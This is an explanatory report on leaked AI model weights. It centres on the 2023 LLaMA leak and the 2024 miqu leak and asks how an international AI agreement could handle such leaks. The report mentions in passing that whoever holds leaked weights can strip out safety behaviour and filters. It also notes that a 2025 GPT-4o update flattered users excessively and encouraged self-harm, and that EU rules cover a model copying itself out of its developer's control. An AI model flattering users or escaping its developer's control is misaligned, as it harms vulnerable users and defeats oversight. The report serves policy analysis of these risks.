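# Leaked AI model weights as unplanned open release

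## What a weight leak is and why an AI agreement would have to deal with it

A weight leak is the public spread of an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, without the developer's consent. The two best-known cases are LLaMA, a language model from the American company Meta, in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that circulated under the name miqu in 2024. In both cases, the developer had given the model only to selected outsiders before it became available for anyone to download. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to limit dangerous AI. Leaks matter to such an agreement because it would bind only the states that sign it, while leaked weights can spread to any country.

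### Weights, and what it costs to copy them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program turns text into numbers, then combines these with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, until it has a score for each possible next word. Different models use similar programs, and most of the differences in what they can do come from their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

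Developers create a model's weights through training, in which they start from random values and adjust them repeatedly using enormous quantities of text. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

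Training produces an ordinary file. For example, a model with one trillion weights of two bytes each makes a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Rounding each weight to half a byte gives a quantised copy, which is slightly less accurate but a quarter of the size, so it transfers in a little over an hour. Copying the file costs almost nothing, although the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The copier doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

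Running a leaked model is far easier than training one, but it still takes substantial hardware. A trillion-weight model needs a server with several hundred gigabytes of fast memory, and serving millions of users takes many such servers. The largest models therefore won't run on a laptop, but a company, a university or almost any government could run them.

### Why nobody can recall a public copy

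A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers also keeps several controls over the model's use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists them: the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. These controls all depend on requests passing through the host's machines, so none of them work on a copy that someone else runs. The new holder can also train the model further, remove its safety behaviour, merge it with other models and pass on the result. Making such a derivative model requires no help from the original developer, who may never learn of it.

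*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two episodes at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August 2025 it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

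Deletion helps a little. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern that identifies a copy even after someone has modified it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarking among the tools for tracing a model's descendants. A watermark shows the developer where a model came from but does not help get it back. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later.

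### Sharing a model and losing control of it

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and use without restriction. Most steps between these levels matter less for the spread of capabilities than where the weights are held. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available.

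Under hosted access, people use a model over the internet while the weights stay with the developer. Even without the weights, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

In a gated release, the developer sends the weights to approved applicants or customers, who promise not to pass them on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* places this between closed and open access. Gating limits spread less than that middle position suggests, because once the developer has sent the file, it relies only on the recipients' promise. The leaked copies of both LLaMA and miqu came from approved recipients. In an open-weight release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download, without requiring that promise.

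A developer can also lose control of a model's weights without consenting to it. A leak makes the weights public, whereas a thief keeps them and may never reveal the theft.

| | Who can run and alter the model | Does the world know? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Gated release | The developer and approved recipients | Usually | Only if recipients cooperate |
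| Open-weight release | Anyone | Yes | No |
| Leak | Anyone | Yes | No |
| Theft | The developer and the thief | Perhaps never | No |

The table has the same entries for a leak and an open-weight release, and the two are much the same for someone who downloads the file a week later. But a company that plans to publish a model can prepare for it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or testing how the model behaves after hostile retraining. If the company plans to host the model instead, it can put much of its protection in separate filters that screen requests and answers, and a leak of the weights does not include them. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the model can trivially disable such filters even when the developer supplies them. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues expect stolen closed weights to carry the risks of open ones, potentially without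 any of the mitigations.

Closed models are more capable on average than downloadable ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by less than one year, a gap called the open-weight lag. A leak of the best closed model would immediately eliminate this lag for everyone.

The difference between a leak and a theft matters for an agreement between states. A leak makes the model available to rival governments, criminals, students and the developer's competitors. It also happens in the open, so governments learn of it and can start on defences. A theft gives the model to one taker, perhaps a foreign intelligence service, which has good reason not to share it because the model is worth more if others don't have it. Far fewer people gain access, but the one who does may be the party the agreement was meant to restrain, and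 the other side may keep planning without knowing about the theft.

This secrecy also makes thefts hard to count. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none had taken place, because a successful thief stays quiet and the victim may not have noticed. A theft can also become a leak if the thief posts the file online.

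### States inside and outside an agreement

An agreement among states to limit dangerous AI would bind some states, called parties, but not other states or groups, called non-parties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a version in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model, while some states with much less, though not negligible, ability to build advanced AI stay outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is stricter with non-parties. Only parties could own or operate the AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and non-parties would have no access to them.

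Both designs depend on training a leading model taking chips, money and skill that few outsiders have. This keeps a non-party from training such a model, but does much less to keep it from running one that a laboratory inside the agreement has already trained. A cap on training does not stop anyone from copying a finished model, because copying involves no training. A laboratory could obey the cap and a non-party's ministry could still be using a copy of its model the following week.

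Finke recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing. His representative case is a non-party that has acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so that much notice should leave the parties time to stay ahead. A copied model, however, arrives in hours. The outsider would match only that model and would still need the chips to train a better one, but the parties would lose the warning time that the four-month recommendation assumes.

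A leak could also give a party a reason to leave the agreement. International law lets a state leave a treaty, under narrow conditions, when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-party having a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. If a party gave up an advantage under the agreement and a non-party then gained it by downloading leaked weights, the party could at least begin to make that argument.

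Drafters could respond with two kinds of obligation. The first is a release rule, which sets out which weights developers may publish or hand over, and to whom. The draft treaty quotes a clause from weapons law that could serve as a model, under which parties "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". Such a rule governs decisions to transfer, so a state whose laboratory is burgled has not broken it.

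A weight-security duty is an obligation to protect weights against leak and theft, whether or not anyone meant to release them. It would cover matters such as who may enter the server room and how many people hold a copy. Gated release falls under both this duty and a release rule. The release rule would cover sending the weights to a customer, and the security duty would cover stopping the customer's employee from posting them online.

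If an AI agreement aims to keep capabilities from non-parties, its drafters have to decide whether it should bind parties to protect model weights as firmly as it binds them not to publish them.

An outsider with a copy of a model's weights can do the same things with it whether the developer published it, a customer posted it or a spy took it. That is a reason to treat leaks like open releases, but it doesn't account for how often each of these happens or how many outsiders each one reaches. If companies keep publishing models that trail the best by some months, guarding the best ones only delays outsiders' access to similar abilities by those months, and limiting that access depends mostly on the release rule. If a release rule does stop publication, the lag grows, every closed model becomes a more attractive target, and security matters more. Distillation makes security matter less, since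 outsiders may be able to use hosted access to train a model with much of the same ability, however well the developer guards the weights. A security duty that is enough to stop a careless customer may also do little against a determined intelligence service.

### What is in force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement in force between states sets rules for releasing model weights or requires that they be kept secure.

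The most developed general treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which is meant to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains neither obligation and is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no other ratification among 21 signatories.

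After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The one concrete point to emerge, as the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it, is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The AsiaOne article does not mention weights, and neither side has explained how even the military commitment will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could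 hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so a binding rule on weights does not look close.

Other governments have asked for more, though these are still only requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release and raise the possibility of an international body that could verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, covered the proposal that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made at the UN General Assembly later that week.

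The White House and some leading AI companies issued a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in October. It is voluntary, as Londono (2026) explained in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, and it creates no obligations between states.

European Union law comes closest to imposing a duty to secure model weights. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. The Act's code of practice extends this duty to cover a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But the Act regulates companies and is not an agreement among states to keep capabilities from outsiders. The duty also doesn't stop a provider from publishing the weights, and it ends once the provider does so or securely deletes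 the model.

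## Case report: the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023

Meta lost control of its LLaMA weights in March 2023, when no duty like the EU's was in force. It had sent them to outside researchers, and a week later the weights were on a public message board. As far as anyone outside the company knows, there was no break-in.

### From the announcement to the torrent

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers worldwide in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use.

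Meta had taken a more open approach in November 2022 with Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, which it published with a chatbot that anyone could try. The chatbot cited papers that didn't exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, connected the restrictions on LLaMA to that episode. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the same explanation on X when people asked why they had to apply for access.

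On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Analytics India Magazine, in *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, took this as mockery of the application process.

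The leaked files were genuine. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, published by The Verge on 8 March, reported that several researchers who had downloaded the torrent considered it legitimate. One of them, the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante, compared it with Meta's official version and found that the two matched. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's authenticity or origin, but Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said in a statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

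### The mirror and the takedown notices

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, gave the most detailed account of how the model spread, in an interview transcript that he posted under his username, shawwn (2023). He started downloading the torrent but found that it would take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident, and the link still worked.

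The link downloaded the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, all four models total about 235 gigabytes, which would take around 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser was experimenting with them within about half an hour, and he told others about the link on Twitter.

Meta closed the link within two hours. At about two in the morning, Presser spent 90 minutes setting up a mirror, a second copy for others to download. Sending hundreds of gigabytes to each downloader would normally have cost him thousands of dollars in transfer fees, but Cloudflare had launched a storage service that didn't charge those fees. His announcement passed 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, though nobody has published a count.

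Presser thought the leaker was an outsider whom Meta had approved, since the company sent its download links to approved applicants. He expected that Meta could find the person by checking the link in the torrent against its records, but Meta does not appear to have named anyone. Pineau's remark about circumventing the approval process is consistent with Presser's account, and it would also fit an applicant who had lied on the form. The link is good evidence that the leaked copy was one Meta had sent out.

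Within days Meta was asking websites to remove the model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* covered an early request to GitHub. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, had shared the request while warning users not to upload the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down Presser's repository, llama-dl, and to act against his account. Meta said most of the copies made by other users were equally infringing, so GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's original.

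Presser's repository offered a script for downloading the weights from his mirror, so the 403 repositories removed were mostly copies of that short script, not of LLaMA itself. Removing them made the model harder to find by searching GitHub but did not affect the torrent or the copies already on people's own machines. Meta based the notice on copyright, and the section on legal texts discusses whether copyright protects weights at all.

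Meta's quickest response was to close the link, which took less than two hours. This was too late because someone with a complete copy was willing to host it. An agreement that relied on parties to contain a leak after discovering it would have the same problem, so a weight-security duty has to focus almost entirely on preventing leaks.

### How strong the model was

Meta's own researchers published the main measurements of LLaMA's performance. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most tests. The 65-billion-weight model was competitive with the best models in their comparison, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, neither of which outsiders could download.

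OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared. The table gives percentage scores on three tests. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. HumanEval tests models on writing short programs, and GSM8K on solving school mathematics problems. The GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM scores come from Touvron and colleagues, and the other two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

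| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 43.9 | – | – |
| LLaMA (13 billion) | 46.9 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA (65 billion) | 63.4 | 23.7 | 50.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 69.3 | 26.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 67.0 | 92.0 |

Meta and OpenAI each ran their own tests, and OpenAI had included some GSM8K practice problems in GPT-4's training data, so small differences in scores mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. The biggest leaked model was well ahead of GPT-3, somewhat behind GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and far behind it at programming, and GPT-4 was far ahead of all three.

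The leak gave people a fairly capable model that they could run privately and alter as they liked. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could already use GPT-3.5 through hosted access. Because LLaMA was not the best closed model, its leak did not eliminate the lag between open-weight and closed models, as a leak of the best one would have.

LLaMA also improved on earlier downloadable models, though by how much depends on the comparison. GPT-NeoX, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, scored 33.6 on MMLU. Google's Flan-T5, published in 2022, scored 55.1 after extra training on following instructions. The largest LLaMA reached 68.9 after Touvron and colleagues gave it a little training of that kind. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful publicly available language model at the time.

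LLaMA was cheap to train by today's standards. Touvron and colleagues put the final training run for the largest model at about 21 days on 2,048 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Presser mentioned a rental price of about $2 an hour for that type of chip, which would put the cost of the run at around $2 million. Failed attempts, staff and smaller experiments would add to that, but many governments could have afforded the total. The 2023 leak saved such a government some months of work by skilled engineers, and a leak of a leading model now would save it far more.

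The leaked model wasn't a ready-made chatbot, because Meta had trained it only to continue text. A user had to write the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing hardware would be the main constraint, since most people didn't own machines that could run the largest version.

For a few days many people on Twitter thought the model was bad. Presser traced the poor output to the settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed the settings and thought the output then came close to GPT-3's. He published his version, so everyone else who had the weights could benefit from one experienced person's fix.

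### What people built, and whether they needed the leak

The hardware obstacle shrank almost as fast. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer's processor. It relies on quantised copies of the model. At half a byte per weight, the 13-billion-weight version takes up about 6.5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from that month, mentioned that the computer scientist Simon Willison had that version running on a MacBook and that another user had fitted the largest LLaMA model onto a single data-centre chip.

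Gerganov's program contains no weights. Anyone with an approved copy of the model could have written it, because Meta had published a description of the model's design and the code for running it. But without the leak, few people would have had a use for the program, since they would have needed Meta's permission to get a model to run. The leak gave more people a model to run, and some of them volunteered to improve the program.

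Alpaca did not need the leak, because Meta had given Stanford University the weights under the research licence, as VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* confirmed. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). They generated the examples with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, a form of distillation.

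The Stanford team initially held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, and it took down the public demonstration soon after launch. But it had already published the training examples and code, so someone with the leaked LLaMA weights could repeat the procedure without asking anybody. Approved recipients elsewhere could do the same, but only within the licence.

Academics at several American universities released Vicuna at the end of March. They trained the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. When they had GPT-4 compare answers, it rated Vicuna at more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The test was preliminary, and a model used as a judge can give higher scores to answers that sound like its own. The score is therefore better evidence that Vicuna had learned ChatGPT's style than that it had matched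 ChatGPT's ability.

Meta's application process was meant for academics, so a project like Vicuna could have gone ahead without the leak. To respect the licence, the Vicuna team first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to an original copy of LLaMA to get a working model. This was legitimate for users with an approved copy, but after the leak everybody else could download the original too.

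The licence still had some force after the leak. In June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people were widely respecting the ban on commercial use, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible, because a company that built a product on the model would have risked a lawsuit. An army or criminal group that wasn't party to the licence would have had much less to fear. The leak thus gave the most freedom to people who didn't care about the licence. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made a similar complaint to CyberScoop within days of the leak.

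Most of these projects would therefore have been technically possible without the leak. But the leak greatly increased the number of people who could take part, and it ended Meta's control over who they were. For an agreement meant to keep capabilities from non-parties, that loss of control matters more than whether a particular chatbot would have existed anyway.

### The senators' letter

Three months after the leak, two US senators asked Meta to account for it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley's office published the full text of their 6 June letter to Zuckerberg in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

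The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta should have expected the model to spread and had apparently not meaningfully assessed that risk. They also objected that LLaMA had few safeguards. It wrote a note impersonating someone's son who needs money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

They put nine numbered questions to Meta and asked for answers by 15 June. Several would be useful to anyone drafting a weight-security duty:

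- how many researchers had Meta approved, and by what criteria had it chosen them?
- what technical and administrative safeguards were meant to stop those people passing the weights on?
- what had Meta done since the leak to track where the model went and how people used it?
- had it considered hosted access, or letting researchers work with the model inside an environment that Meta controlled?

The remaining questions covered matters such as the training data and when Meta thought a model should stay private.

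Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. As a result, the public still doesn't know how many people had LLaMA when it leaked. The number matters because sharing a model with ten people would call for very different precautions than sharing it with ten thousand.

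Hosted access would have prevented this leak, but it would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage, such as retraining the model or examining its inner workings. Limits on who received the file, or on how they stored it, might also have stopped the leak, while more security on Meta's own servers would have made no difference.

### Predicted and documented misuse

Soon after the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, which CyberScoop quoted, that each widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability, because nobody fully knew what such models could do. The senators warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment.

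Most of the misuse since tied to LLaMA itself has been on a smaller scale. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight model into a chatbot called BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the case is evidence against Meta's vetting rather than a consequence of the leak. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) describes how 4chan users built extremist chatbots after the model became available, and treats them as a new tool for radicalisation. These chatbots are probably the clearest documented harm.

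The senators also cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. In the copy of the letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2023), the footnote for this claim leads to a Vice article about people "trying" to improve their matches.

The case most relevant to an AI agreement came later. Goldman cites a Reuters report of 1 November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Meta had openly released two more generations of Llama by then, and the report does not show that the army's developers used the leaked 2023 weights. But a foreign military's use of an American company's weights would concern the drafters of an agreement regardless of how it obtained them.

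Few harms from the leak have been documented, but that is weak evidence that little harm occurred. Nothing in a phishing email shows which model wrote it, and Meta can't observe copies that run on other people's machines. There are also reasons to think the predicted wave of misuse never came from LLaMA. ChatGPT was stronger and easier to use, and the senators noted that people had already misused it for malware, phishing and fraud. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages. He had a stake in the argument because he ran a company that built open models, but his point about cost is a good one.

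The people who warned about LLaMA may have been wrong about this model but right about the danger of leaks. The programs it wrote for HumanEval's short exercises failed three times out of four, so it could not have been much help to a capable attacker. Models now find serious flaws in widely used software, so the mild consequences of the 2023 leak are weak evidence of what would happen if one of these models leaked.

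### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the torrent, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Anyone could get the weights, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The leak may have pushed Meta into this open-weight release. If so, the leak's indirect effect was much larger than its direct one.

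The best evidence that the leak influenced Meta's decision to release the next version comes from people inside the company. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. Developers wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open the model up. The messages led to weekly calls about what to do with the next version. Some executives worried about how to make money from a free product and about legal trouble if someone used it for hacking. Zuckerberg heard both sides and decided to release it.

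This account is specific and its mechanism is believable. A gated release would have shown Meta how many people applied, but the leak let developers try the model and discover what they wanted to do with it. It also gave Meta a few months to watch an uncontrolled model circulate, and no disaster followed to strengthen the opponents' case.

Still, LeCun was speaking more than a year later, as a committed supporter of open release whose view had prevailed. Meta's inclination to share also long predated the leak. When LeCun joined the company in 2013, he asked whether it would publish its AI work openly and got an encouraging answer. The restrictions on LLaMA were a reaction to Galactica, so the open release of Llama 2 looks partly like a return to normal.

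Meta told Vice in March 2023 that it stood by its release strategy, and *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. By June, Meta was planning a commercial version, though Zuckerberg had not yet said whether its weights would be open.

Meta also had a business motive for giving its models away, which would have existed without the leak. It was behind OpenAI and Google, and it earned its money from advertising. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would the revenue of a company that sold access.

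The leak probably strengthened the case for releasing Llama 2's weights and may have brought the decision forward, but the evidence does not show that Meta would otherwise have kept them private. People had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times by November 2024, so even a small influence on that decision could have spread capabilities more than Presser's mirror did. A rule restricting releases would have blocked this indirect effect, because Meta could not have responded to the demand by publishing its next model.

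### The missing comparison

There is only indirect evidence of how 2023 would have gone without the leak, and so of what the leak changed. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued to VentureBeat in June that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. By then the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better.

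If Manning was right, the leak gave outsiders roughly a three-month head start. That estimate is probably too low for some uses, because developers had built tools and training methods around LLaMA by June, and some of that work carried over to later models. It may be too high for other uses, since another approved recipient could have leaked the same file in April.

The Falcon model also shows the limits of guarding one company's weights. An emirate-backed institute had trained a comparable model and chosen to publish it, which no security measure at Meta could have prevented. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI and has no connection with the model, asked what US senators were supposed to do about it. Under an international agreement, the answer would depend on whether the Emirates had joined and whether the release rule covered models that capable.

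The case also can't show how often gated releases fail. LLaMA is famous because it leaked, and a gated release that didn't leak would have attracted little attention. Meta said it had shared earlier language models with researchers in a similar way, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. Perhaps the earlier recipients were more careful, or perhaps nobody on 4chan wanted those models. If nobody wanted them, the fact that they stayed private is weak evidence that the same arrangements would protect a stronger model.

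## Case reports: the miqu leak of 2024 and other incidents

In 2024, eleven months after LLaMA became public, another gated model, miqu, leaked through a customer of its developer, Mistral. Mistral, a Paris company, sold access to some models and gave others away. Few other unplanned releases of weights are well documented. In one, somebody broke into the developer's systems, and in another, a company's own researchers published a model before it had passed the required tests.

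### An upload with no named source

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on 4chan that day. Early testers found the model surprisingly good, and people started guessing who had made it.

One clue was that the Hugging Face page told users to format their prompts as they would for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". According to VentureBeat, some people suspected a rogue employee or customer, and others thought Mistral was covertly leaking its own model. The second theory was somewhat plausible because, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* pointed out, Mistral had first released Mixtral, its strongest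 open-weight model at the time, as a torrent.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X on 31 January that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main training finished on the day the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

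Mensch had an interest in making the loss sound minor, and calling the model old did that. His admission that a customer's employee had leaked the file is credible because it reflects badly on a company that sells to businesses. He named neither the customer nor the employee, and it is unclear whether the employee was Miqu Dev or had passed the file to someone else.

He described the model as one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", which suggests that the company had not guarded it closely, although he also spoke of only a few selected customers. As with LLaMA, nobody outside the company knows how many copies existed.

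### How close miqu came to the best models

Users ran the first tests within days and chose the tests themselves. According to The Decoder's summary, miqu equalled or beat Mixtral on most of them and on some beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral kept closed. On one test it beat every language model except GPT-4.

That last result probably came from EQ-Bench, on which VentureBeat reported a score approaching GPT-4's. EQ-Bench tests how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue, so a high score is poor evidence of skill in programming or science. The comparison with Mixtral is more useful because it covered more tests and because anyone could already download Mixtral. It suggests that miqu improved on the best available open-weight models, but not by much.

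The miqu leak probably didn't put outsiders ahead for long. In April 2024 Meta openly released Llama 3, which included a 70-billion-weight model, the same size as miqu. If that model was at least as good as miqu, the leak gave outsiders a model of that quality less than three months earlier than open releases would have.

Miqu was much closer to the best models of its day than LLaMA had been. VentureBeat described GPT-4, then ten months old, as still the strongest model in the world by most benchmarks. Two leaks don't establish a trend, but they show that a company can lose control of a model fairly close to the best after giving it to customers, in the same way that Meta lost control of a weaker one.

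### Undoing the quantisation

Quantisation made miqu easier to share. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. The smaller copy fits in the combined memory of two high-end gaming graphics cards.

By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, a user known as 152334H had posted what Labonne called a "good unquantized version" of the model, even though only a quantised copy had leaked and rounding the weights permanently discards information. Labonne expected people to train it further and produce versions that beat GPT-4 "pretty soon".

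As a simplified example, suppose a weight is 0.7312 in the original model and the quantised copy can store only multiples of 0.1. The copy then holds 0.7. Converting it back to higher precision gives 0.7000, which makes the file larger but doesn't restore the lost digits, so the converted model is no more accurate than the quantised one.

The conversion to higher precision helps when someone trains the model further. Training changes each weight in tiny steps. If weights had to be multiples of 0.1, a step of 0.003 from 0.7 would be lost, because 0.703 would round back to 0.7. At higher precision, the weight can move to 0.703, then 0.706. The conversion therefore gave outsiders a model they could retrain with ordinary tools or merge with others, though they had to start from slightly damaged weights.

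A weight-security duty needs to protect quantised copies about as well as the originals, because the copies are easier to move and run, and outsiders can build derivative models from them. A rule limited to the developer's full-precision file would not have covered miqu, which was a quantised copy.

### Why Mistral left the files up

Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mensch commented on the upload that its poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. By contrast, Meta had sent takedown requests to GitHub within weeks of its own leak.

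Some users wanted Hugging Face to act anyway. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user argued that the platform should remove the model unless the poster explained its origin in detail. The user wrote that leaving it up would disrespect Mistral's contributions and set a precedent that discouraged other organisations from sharing their work. Most replies were hostile. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another was putting it on a torrent. A third urged staff to ask Mistral before removing anything, since the company didn't seem to mind.

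Another reply defended leaks by arguing that Llama 2 would not exist without the unauthorised release of its predecessor. The evidence about Meta's decision does not support so strong a claim, but the reply shows that some users had come to see leaks as a way to push companies towards openness. People who think this way have a motive to leak that is unrelated to money or espionage, and a promise not to share the weights may not stop them.

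Mistral's relaxed response made commercial sense, because the company had newer models and the leak brought it attention. A government trying to keep capabilities from non-parties to an agreement would have had more reason for concern, since an old model that barely competes with its developer's current products can still be better than anything a non-party has. Parties therefore could not count on developers to protect older weights out of self-interest.

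### The open-weight model underneath

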